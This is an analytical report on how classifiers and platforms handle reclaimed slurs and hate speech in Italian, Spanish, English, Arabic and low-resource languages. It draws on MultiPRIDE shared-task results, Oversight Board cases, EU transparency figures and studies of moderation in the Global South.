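Suppose outsiders call valley people "valley rats", and valley people have adopted the name. "Morning, valley rats!" is a greeting if a valley person posts it in a local football group, and abuse if an outsider posts it under a video of a valley wedding. A classifier that receives only the text has to give both posts the same label. As with *aboki*, this will probably be the term's more common label in the training data.

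People also find reclaimed slurs hard to recognise. In *ReCLAIM Project* (Cuccarini, Draetta and colleagues, 2024), three expert annotators read 1,742 Italian tweets containing terms such as *frocio* and *ricchione*, both slurs for gay men. The majority judged 168 tweets to be reclaimed, and agreement between annotators, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.57. In one tweet, the writer says the world is shouting that they are a hopeless *ricchione*, and agrees. The writer could be a gay man being defiant or a straight man joking about himself.

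The feminine form *frocia* appeared in 67 of the 217 tweets on which the annotators disagreed. Cuccarini's team suggest that the word's history confused them, because *frocia* began as a reclaimed word and, unlike *frocio*, has never been an ordinary slur.

They also prompted a Qwen model to identify the reclaimed uses without giving it any examples. Its macro-F1 ranged from 0.43 to 0.58 across four prompts. Two of the prompts scored below 0.47, the score for answering "not reclaimed" every time. The best prompt listed all the words in question.

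*Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (Dorn, Kezar and colleagues, 2024) tested five off-the-shelf models on English sentences built from 109 templates for harmless uses of LGBTQ+ slurs. Gender-queer annotators had rated how harmful each sentence would be depending on the speaker. The models had high false positive rates for the reclaimed slurs.

### The MultiPRIDE test

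MultiPRIDE was a shared task at EVALITA 2026, an evaluation campaign for Italian language technology. The organisers searched existing collections of posts from 2020 to 2022 for words related to homosexuality, including slurs. To find more reclaimed uses, they kept posts that also contained terms such as "pride", "rainbow" or "rights". This left 4,983 posts in Italian, Spanish and English.

The organisers recruited 165 native speakers and tried to balance them by gender and by whether they identified as LGBTQ+. Five people per post judged whether it used the LGBTQ+ terms in a reclaimed way, and the majority decided the label. Nineteen teams then trained classifiers on 60% of the posts, and the organisers tested them on the rest. The table shows the best text-only result in each language. The last two columns are calculated from the published scores and class sizes.

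| Language | Posts | Reclaimed | Krippendorff's alpha | Best macro-F1 | Reclaimed test posts found | Other posts wrongly labelled reclaimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 1,811 | 346 (19.1%) | 0.60 | 0.90 | 110 of 139 | 15 of 586 |
| Spanish | 1,461 | 221 (15.1%) | 0.30 | 0.78 | 52 of 88 | 28 of 497 |
| English | 1,711 | 147 (8.6%) | 0.16 | 0.64 | 22 of 59 | 45 of 626 |

The winning English system did only modestly better than labelling every post "not reclaimed", which would give a macro-F1 of between 0.45 and 0.48. If a platform used the system to exempt reclaimed slurs from removal, it would miss 37 of the 59 reclaimed posts and wrongly exempt 45 other posts.

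Not all of those 45 would be attacks, because the "not reclaimed" class combines hostile posts with neutral ones. One neutral post in the training data mocks people who use a slur for gay men, calling them insecure 13-year-olds. A platform therefore can't use these labels alone to decide what to remove, because it would also need to know whether a post attacks anyone.

### Why Italian looked easy

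Many of the Italian posts contain a word that strongly predicts the label. *Forcio*, *forci* and *forcia* are altered spellings of *frocio* and its other forms, and in the test set they occur only in reclaimed posts. Only five of the 456 test posts with the word *trans* are reclaimed. A classifier could therefore score well by memorising these words, without learning to recognise the writer's intention.

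The usual spellings *frocio* and *froci* are a harder test, with 43 reclaimed uses and 105 others. Scores for those posts alone would be a better measure of how well the classifiers handle an ambiguous slur.

The altered spelling is still useful evidence, since people who use the word in a friendly way seem to share it as a convention. But it would stop being useful if hostile users adopted it. Searching for terms such as "pride" creates a similar problem, which Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge. A classifier may learn that a slur next to "pride" is reclaimed, and then fail to recognise reclaimed slurs in banter between friends who don't use such terms.

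### Why English was hard

English has more text and software than any other language, so a lack of either cannot explain its low score. The training set had only 88 reclaimed English posts, compared with 207 in Italian, and no spelling reliably identified the English ones. The English labels were also less certain. Annotator agreement had an alpha of only 0.16, so many labels may depend on a single vote.

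The labels can be debatable. In one official example, the writer says they use "tranny" only when working on cars, presumably for the transmission, because trans people are "too fabulous" for an abbreviation. The example is labelled "reclaimed", although the writer refuses to use the word for people.

The English posts came from a dataset by Zsisku, Zubiaga and Dubossarsky (2024), described in *Hate Speech Detection and Reclaimed Language*. They collected posts to study reclaimed slurs and fine-tuned an existing model on them to reduce false positives. MultiPRIDE's annotators judged that fewer than one in eleven of the posts selected from this dataset used a slur in a reclaimed way, so even a dataset built to study reclaimed slurs may contain few clear examples.

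A language model won only in English, where the winning team gave Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, information about possible reclaimed terms in each post. In Spanish, the same approach found 80 of the 88 reclaimed posts but wrongly labelled 116 others as reclaimed. It would protect more members of the group than the Spanish winner would, but could also let more abuse through. Few teams used language models as their main classifier, and stronger models have appeared since, so the results are weak evidence of what current models can do.

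Artificial examples did not reliably make up for the shortage of real ones. In *I2C At MultiPRIDE*, Vázquez-Ramos, Mata-Vázquez and Pachón-Álvarez (2026) used a program that swaps words for similar ones to expand 342 reclaimed posts in Italian, Spanish and English to 1,500. Their XLM-R model reached a macro-F1 of 0.91 on their validation data, but only 0.84 in Italian, 0.71 in Spanish and 0.57 in English on the official tests. They set aside the validation posts after creating the new ones, so altered copies of the same post could end up in both the training and validation data.

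In *Challenger at MultiPRIDE*, Bayrami Asl Tekanlou, Bakhtiyarzadeh and Razmara (2026) tried to remove labelling errors by dropping training posts that a simple classifier flagged as mislabelled. This is risky for reclaimed slurs, because the classifier can flag a correctly labelled friendly post if most posts with the same word are hostile.

### Does it help to know who is writing?

For Italian and Spanish, the organisers also gave teams the authors' profile biographies, which can be informative. One Spanish author writes in her biography that people call her a feminist, a red and a *bollera*, a slur for lesbians. Her post for Pride greets "maricones, bolleras" and others.

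But adding biographies lowered the score in 15 of the 24 comparisons between runs with and without them. It raised the score in the other nine, by 0.034 at most, while the largest drop was 0.155. Teams with large drops blamed generic biographies such as "Music lover" or "Madrid", which added words but no useful information. A team could have changed other parts of its system between runs, so the comparisons do not perfectly isolate the effect of biographies.

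Annotators would still disagree about some posts even if they had reliable information about the author's identity. Chance and colleagues asked 21 members of Black, LGBTQ+ and women's networks in AI to judge posts containing a slur against their own community, using 100 posts for each of three slurs. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was only 0.06 for the n-word, 0.15 for the f-word and 0.21 for the b-word. On whether to report a post as hate speech, agreement was 0.18 when annotators assumed that the author belonged to the group and 0.15 when they assumed that the author did not.

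Low agreement is unsurprising because the annotators had no training and the researchers wanted their personal views. Röttger's team found a similar level of agreement when they asked people for personal opinions about hate speech. Still, the annotators' disagreement shows that recruiting from the targeted group does not by itself produce a clear answer. Their different experiences with the words, which they described in interviews, helped to explain why they disagreed.

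Chance's team also compared the annotators' decisions with scores from Perspective API. For the f-word and the n-word, the scores were closer to the decisions annotators made when they assumed an outsider had written the post. A platform relying on those scores would therefore tend to treat posts by members of the group as if outsiders had written them.

### The privacy cost of guessing

MultiPRIDE's *Instruction for Participants* (Draetta, Ferrando and colleagues) suggested that teams could infer from a user's profile whether they belonged to the LGBTQ+ community. One team, AIWizards, trained a model to estimate this from tweets and biographies. Its classifiers scored below the organisers' baseline in both languages, so there was no gain in accuracy to offset the loss of privacy.

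A platform that used this method would have to estimate users' sexuality or gender identity without their consent. A leak or a government demand for the data could put them in danger, even if the estimate was wrong. The method would also protect people who hide their identity for safety the least, because a classifier would find nothing in their profiles to show that they belong to the group.

A writer can instead explain a post when appealing against its removal. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has added a way to give such context, according to the Oversight Board's *Slurs in Positive Context* (2026). The Board is an independent body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions and is funded through a trust the company created. With an explanation, the platform does not have to guess anyone's sexuality, but the explanation could be false and comes only after the platform has removed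 the post.

### Reclaimed words in Arabic and other languages

Human moderators also misjudge reclaimed slurs, even when the writer explains the intent. In November 2021, an Instagram account about queer narratives in Arabic culture posted pictures of words that people use against effeminate men, including *zamel*, *foufou* and *tante*. The caption, in Arabic and English, said that the writer did not "condone or encourage" these uses and wanted to reclaim the words' power.

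The Oversight Board's *Reclaiming Arabic words* (2022) gives the sequence of reviews, all by fluent Arabic speakers:

1. A user reported the post for nudity or sexual activity, and a moderator left it up.
2. Another user reported it as sexual solicitation, and a moderator removed it as hate speech.
3. The writer appealed, and a moderator restored it.
4. Another user reported it as hate speech, and a moderator removed it again.
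5. The writer appealed again, and a moderator upheld the removal.

Meta restored the post after one of its employees happened to flag it for internal review. The Board ruled that removing it had been a clear error, because Meta's policy allowed people to use slurs "self-referentially or in an empowering way" and to quote hate speech to condemn it. Meta did not require moderators to record their reasons, so it could not explain why three of the five had made the same mistake.

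The case also showed that a word's status can vary by region within a language. After the Board selected the case, Meta reviewed *zamel* and removed it from its "Arabic" list of slurs, but kept it on the list for the Maghreb (north-west Africa). The Hausa word *aboki* can also need different treatment in different regions.

In June 2026, the Oversight Board described five more wrongly removed posts, four of them in languages other than English:

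| Language | Word | Use in the post |
|---|---|---|
| Greek | *poustis*, a slur for gay men | A drag queen describes herself |
| Turkish | *ibne*, a slur for gay men | A man in Berlin describes himself |
| Spanish, in Ecuador | *cholo*, a slur for poorer indigenous and mestizo people | A user greets a friend affectionately |
| Hindi | *chamar*, a caste slur | A user tells the story of the revolutionary Udaiya Chamar |

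In the Hindi post, the supposed slur was part of the man's name. Meta accepts in *Slurs in Positive Context* (2026) that all five removals were mistakes. The Oversight Board also reviewed a Brazilian Portuguese post honouring older lesbian couples, which Meta had removed over a slur for lesbians. In a statement quoted by The Advocate, Meta acknowledged that the word appeared in a "reclaimed, positive, self-referential context".

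These cases show that reclaimed slurs cause mistakes in many languages, but not how often. When the Board decided the Arabic case, Meta did not separately measure how accurately it enforced its hate speech rules on reclaimed uses. A search in late 2026 also found no labelled dataset of reclaimed slurs in a low-resource language, and so no basis for estimating how many such posts a classifier would wrongly flag in Tigrinya, Hausa or Wolof.

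### Which safeguards are worth using?

A separate label would let annotators mark a slur as reclaimed whether or not the post is offensive. Adding the label to an existing scheme takes little work, but reclaimed uses are rare. To find 200 of them at MultiPRIDE's rates, a team would have to label about 1,050 posts selected like the Italian ones, or about 2,300 selected like the English ones. Publishing every annotator's vote would let people using the data tell clear cases from posts that only three out of five annotators considered reclaimed.

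Exempting slurs that writers apply to themselves is simpler than deciding whether the word is reclaimed, because "I am a *ricchione*" attacks nobody else even if the writer is straight. In one MultiPRIDE post, a man complains that people in a Pride parade shouted that he was a *marica* too. MultiPRIDE's organisers labelled the post "not reclaimed", but repeating a slur that others aimed at him is no reason to remove it.

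An exemption for self-reference would protect the drag queen, but it would miss other harmless uses, such as the greeting to a friend and the story of Udaiya Chamar. It could also let someone attack a group by claiming to belong to it, as in "I'm from the valley, and we valley rats are all thieves." The exemption should therefore cover only the slur, and the classifier should check the rest of the post as usual.

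Human review works only if moderators have enough context. In a 2025 Argentine case, described in the Oversight Board's *Reclaimed Slurs Removal Shows Errors in Instagram Carousel Moderation*, a political poem ran across eight images, but the moderator could see only the one with the slurs. In an Arabic case, fluent moderators and a caption stating the writer's purpose were not enough. Reviewers also need examples of reclaimed uses from the communities concerned.

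Those communities can also help make the lists of terms. They are more likely than outsiders to know a spelling like *forcio*, the regions where a word is hostile, and which words people have begun to reclaim. A list made without such knowledge can include words that are not slurs. In *Comment on Kenyan Politics Using a Designated Slur*, the Oversight Board found that Meta should not have classed "tugeges", a negative term for a group of Kenyan voters, as a slur when the comment appeared.

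Members of a community also disagree about their own words, and the meanings change, so a word list should not trigger automatic removal or exemption. It is more useful for choosing which posts to send to a reviewer who knows the community.

Petrova (2026), in *Reclaimed hate speech backfires by desensitizing listeners, study finds*, reports experiments in which hearing reclaimed homophobic language made some heterosexual listeners less sensitive to ordinary hate speech. This is an argument against protecting every reclaimed use. It could be a reason not to recommend posts containing reclaimed slurs to strangers, but it is a weak reason to delete them, since that would punish members of the targeted group for other people's reactions.

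For a team with little money, the best starting point is probably to work with the communities concerned to list ambiguous terms, make a narrow exemption for self-reference, and review the remaining posts that contain those terms. This does not require a model trained on reclaimed slurs, and the reviewers' decisions can supply the labelled examples that these languages lack.

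## How do platforms moderate in these languages?

Large platforms combine automatic decisions with human review, but they employ few reviewers for small languages. Outside the European Union, they publish very little about how accurate their decisions are in each language.

### From a score to an action

When a post gets a high score, a platform can delete it, show it to fewer people (demotion), cover it with a warning, stop it from earning advertising money or queue it for a moderator.

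The thresholds should depend on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Let p be the probability that a post is offensive, M the harm from leaving an offensive post up, F the harm from removing a harmless one, and r the cost of a moderator's check, all in the same units. Leaving the post up does p × M harm on average, and removing it does (1 − p) × F. If moderators always decide correctly, platforms minimize the average total of harm and checking costs by leaving the post up when p is below r/M, removing it when p is above 1 − r/F, and sending it to a moderator when p is in between.

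This table applies the formulas to a platform that allows swearing. The costs are invented, and r is 1.

| Class | Suitable action | Cost of a miss (M) | Cost of a false alarm (F) | Leave up below | Remove without review above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profanity | Leave up, but let users filter it out | 0: swearing is allowed | 10: a harmless post disappears | Any score | Never |
| Insult | Remove, or warn the writer | 5: the target suffers or stops posting | 10: a joke between friends disappears | 0.20 | 0.90 |
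| Abuse | Limit reach at once, remove after review | 20: hatred of a group spreads | 20: someone who condemned abuse loses the post and perhaps the account | 0.05 | 0.95 |

Abuse is the most harmful class, but here a post needs a higher score to be removed automatically as abuse than as an insult, because a false alarm for abuse also does more damage. A much lower score is enough to send the post to a moderator.

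If a check counts as a loss of 4 instead of 1 because hardly anyone on the staff reads the language, review never has the lowest expected loss for insults. The platform would then remove every post that scores above F/(F + M), or 0.67, and leave the rest. About a third of the posts just above that threshold would be harmless.

All this assumes that scores match real probabilities, which they may not in ordinary traffic, where offensive posts are rare.

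### What Facebook does with different violations

Meta (2025) describes a similar process in its EU transparency report for Facebook. Software estimates how likely a post is to violate a policy and determines whether to act on it automatically. Before launching a new classifier, Meta runs it on current posts without enforcing its decisions, which reviewers check. The figures below cover the EU from January to June 2025.

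| Violation | Posts removed | Share removed automatically | Appeals | Restored after appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful conduct | 923,388 | 49% | 197,216 | 22,804 (12%) |
| Bullying and harassment | 1,355,744 | 15% | 312,166 | 54,020 (17%) |
| Violence and incitement | 682,851 | 11% | 120,055 | 19,443 (16%) |
| Spam | 10,943,611 | 99% | 389,031 | 105,829 (27%) |

Some restored posts belong to appeals from an earlier period, so the last column is approximate. People made most of the decisions about bullying, perhaps because whether a remark is an insult depends on who is talking to whom.

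Meta also demoted 48,115 posts for hateful conduct, nearly all automatically. It received 9,516 appeals against these demotions and reversed 4,358 (46%), a far higher share than for removals. Meta may demote posts when it is less certain that they break a rule, which would explain the difference. Swearing has a milder penalty. Meta barred 24,659 pieces of content from earning money because of "strong language".

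### Maltese, Estonian and Latvian against French and German

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms with at least 45 million users in the EU to publish the number of their moderators and the accuracy of their automated systems for each official EU language. These are Meta's figures for the first half of 2025:

| Language | Reviewers, Facebook and Instagram | Monthly Facebook users | Automatic actions later reversed, Facebook |
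|---|---|---|---|
| Maltese | 1 | Under 1 million (Malta) | 24.7% |
| Estonian | 3 | Under 1 million (Estonia) | 6.4% |
| Latvian | 3 | 1.1 million (Latvia) | 10.2% |
| French | 606 | 42.9 million (France) | 15.7% |
| German | 635 | 37.1 million (Germany and Austria) | 18.5% |

Meta has about 17 reviewers per million users for German and fewer than three for Latvian. The comparison is rough, because many people in Latvia post in Russian, and Meta has additional reviewers for languages that are not official in the EU. A team of three also cannot review posts around the clock, because at 40 hours each they can cover at most 120 of the week's 168 hours. Meta has another 4,600 reviewers worldwide, but they handle material such as nudity, which requires no language skills, and cannot assess insults in Latvian.

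The number of reviewers does not predict the reversal rate. Maltese has the highest rate of the 24 languages, but Italian, with 343 reviewers, is close behind at 23.1%, and Irish, with none, has a rate of 6.3%. A low rate can mean that the software makes few mistakes, that few users appeal, or that nobody handling the appeals can recognise a mistake. Meta calls the rate only an approximate indicator, because some errors are never reversed and some reversals do not correct an error.

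The rates by language also combine every kind of violation. Spam made up 56% of Facebook's automatic removals in the EU, and hateful conduct only 2.3%. The Latvian rate is therefore very weak evidence of how well the software handles Latvian insults.

Reversals cannot reveal abuse that the software missed, either. Recall measures this, and the EU's new common template requires platforms to publish it. The first reports to use the template cover the second half of 2025. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examines those of eight platforms. Facebook reported 100% accuracy, 96% precision and 52% recall. By its own measurement, it missed nearly half of the violating posts, but its accuracy still rounds to 100% because almost all posts are harmless. YouTube reported 0.15% recall for users' content, which is so low that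 the company probably measured something different from the other platforms.

Only Facebook and Instagram gave these scores for all 24 official EU languages. X covered seven. TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube reported by country instead, so readers cannot tell whether a classifier does worse on Latvian posts than on Russian ones from the same city. No platform has to report anything for Tigrinya, Hausa or Quechua, because these are not official EU languages.

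### Four languages outside Europe

For most low-resource languages, the available evidence comes from users and moderators. Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur (2025), in *Content Moderation in the Global South*, compared four languages for the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), an American non-profit. They surveyed 562 frequent social media users in ten countries between April 2024 and March 2025. They also interviewed users, moderators and company staff, and held discussions with NLP researchers.

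| Language | Countries | Users who reported removals or restrictions | A problem in human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maghrebi Arabic | Morocco, Algeria, Tunisia | 41% | Moderators judge dialects from across the Arab world |
| Kiswahili | Kenya, Tanzania | 22% | Mostly Kenyan moderators judge Tanzanian posts |
| Tamil | India, Sri Lanka | 58% | Moderators get English machine translations without being told the original language |
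| Quechua | Peru, Ecuador, Bolivia | 42% | A few moderators cover varieties that differ greatly |

The percentages are not error rates, because frequent users have more posts that could be removed and some removals were surely justified. The interviews are more useful for explaining how mistakes happen.

Former moderators said that the policies for Quechua had been translated from English into Spanish and then into Quechua, and that the examples of offensive words meant little in Quechua. The moderators left some harmful posts up because the terms had no Spanish equivalent and so broke no written rule. A company representative said that the company sometimes machine-translated Quechua posts into Spanish for review. Some users had noticed the weak enforcement and switched to Quechua to post things they expected a platform to remove in Spanish.

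Moderators told Elswah and colleagues at CDT that they had to handle 700 to 1,000 items a day or lose income. In an eight-hour shift, that leaves 29 to 41 seconds per item. A moderator from Tunis has little time to look up a Gulf expression at that speed, and the team found that companies rarely consider differences in dialect when assigning work.

Tamil users complained that platforms ignored caste-based harassment because American policies did not list caste as a protected characteristic. But Facebook's list already included caste when Ajvazi and Hardmeier quoted it in 2022, so on Facebook, at least, the failure must lie partly in enforcement.

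Platforms can also adapt their rules to each country. TikTok allows Kenyan users to post about khat, a plant that people chew as a stimulant, but removes such videos from Tanzania. But these rules can suppress posts about women's or LGBTQ+ rights where local norms oppose them. Several moderators also could not remember which rule applied in which country. JamiiForums, a Tanzanian platform, assigns moderators to content from their own country, which seems the best way to handle dialects. It has only three million users, so it is unclear whether a much larger platform could do the same.

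### Missed abuse and wrongful removals

One user in the CDT study experienced both kinds of error. A platform left up posts harassing this person despite repeated reports, but removed the screenshots the person posted to show the harassment. The screenshots contained the same words as the attacks, and classifiers handle quotation badly.

Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that settles disputes between users and platforms under the DSA, provides larger-scale evidence of missed abuse. According to Euronews (2026), it reviewed 1,400 decisions to leave up reported hate speech in the year to March 2026 and disagreed with the platform in 70% of them. Users chose to pursue these cases, so the error rate for all reported posts is probably lower. Most complaints came from France, followed by Belgium and Italy, so platforms miss hate speech in well-resourced languages too.

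A user who wins such a dispute may see no change, because the decisions are not binding. In the first half of 2025, Facebook received 491 decisions from dispute bodies, 295 of them against it, and Meta reports implementing 32%.

Many of the removals that users challenge are also wrong. The European Commission counts 165 million appeals to platforms under the DSA, 30% of which succeeded, though these figures cover every kind of violation. Human review alone does not prevent such mistakes, as the Arabic reclaimed-words case showed.

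### More automation since 2025

In January 2025, Meta announced measures to allow more speech on its platforms. *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed*, a Danish report, cites an analysis by the organisation Digitalt Ansvar, which found that moderation on Instagram in the EU fell by 74% during 2025 as a result of Meta's changes. Fewer removals probably mean fewer wrongful ones but more missed abuse, though the 74% figure does not measure either.

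Meta then began replacing moderators with language models. In March 2026, it announced systems that work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before, and said it would rely less on outside contractors (Meta, 2026). The 98% figure is hard to interpret because many people speak more than one language. A Quechua speaker who also knows Spanish could count towards it even if the systems cannot process Quechua.

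By June, AI was doing half of Meta's content review, according to an Axios report summarised in Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026). *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (The News International, 2026) cites the Financial Times as reporting that Meta aims to have AI do more than 90% of the review for certain kinds of content by the end of the year.

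In November, Meta employees told the Guardian that Meta's new moderation systems often missed nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and removed posts they should have left up. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) also quotes Meta's reply that the systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people and find 10% more violations. Both could be true because Meta's figures are averages, so a large improvement in English and Spanish could outweigh a decline in Kiswahili.

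Worldwide figures have the same weakness, and they also depend on what Meta counts. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives a precision of about 91% for Facebook in mid-2026, so roughly one enforcement action in 11 was a mistake. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) gives wrongful removals in late 2025 as less than 0.1% of all posts, including the vast majority that Meta took no action on. For every 100 billion posts, 0.1% would be 100 million wrongful removals.

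TikTok had 6,354 moderators for the EU in the first half of 2024, none of them dedicated to Maltese or Irish (Kroet, 2024, *TikTok rolls out more European content oversight*). Shopifreaks' *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* (2026) puts the number at 3,738 two years later. TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review, according to Social Media Today.

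### Should software remove posts on its own?

*AfriHate* reports two moderation failures in the Global South: platforms that do not moderate at all, and platforms that censor posts because of a keyword taken out of context. It opposes using models trained on its data for automatic removal and calls for native or near-native speakers to review posts. The modest scores for detecting Hausa hate speech in its own tests support this caution.

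Defenders of automation reply that there are too many posts for people to read and that abuse spreads while it waits for review. Automation also spares moderators from reading the abuse. Heer (2026), in *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*, considers both human and AI moderation seriously flawed and blames Meta's choice to grow so large.

The volume of posts on large platforms is a strong reason to use automation to find offensive ones, since nobody can read everything, but a weaker reason to delete them without human review. At moderators' quotas of 700 to 1,000 items a day, reviewing TikTok's 98 million automatic removals in the EU would have taken about 800 to 1,100 full-time moderators for six months. That is fewer than half the number of moderators TikTok cut after 2024. These quotas are too fast for careful decisions, and videos take longer to review than comments.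 At a third of that speed, TikTok would need between 2,300 and 3,400 moderators, which would be expensive but possible.

Volume is less of an obstacle in smaller languages because they produce fewer posts. At the usual quota, 10 to 13 moderators could read the highest-scoring 1% of Nigerian tweets, about 9,200 a day. At a third of that speed, the same work would take about 30 to 40 moderators. It is harder to hire people who know the country's languages and regions, and to pay them for work that brings a platform little revenue.

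Speed is a better argument for fully automatic removal, especially of threats and incitement, but a platform can limit a post's reach immediately and let a native speaker decide whether to delete it. This still harms the writer if the classifier is wrong, though less than deletion does. Fully automatic removal is easier to defend for spam, because recognizing spam depends little on dialect or tone.

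The case for human review would weaken if software proved more accurate than native speakers in a particular language. Meta promises in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* to switch to new systems only when they consistently do better than the old ones in all its tests. To apply that standard to Kiswahili or Tamil, Meta would have to test each language separately, with reviewers from the main regions where it is spoken. With a random sample of 400 removed posts per language, it could measure a precision of 90% to within about three percentage points, and moderators already handle more posts than that in a day.
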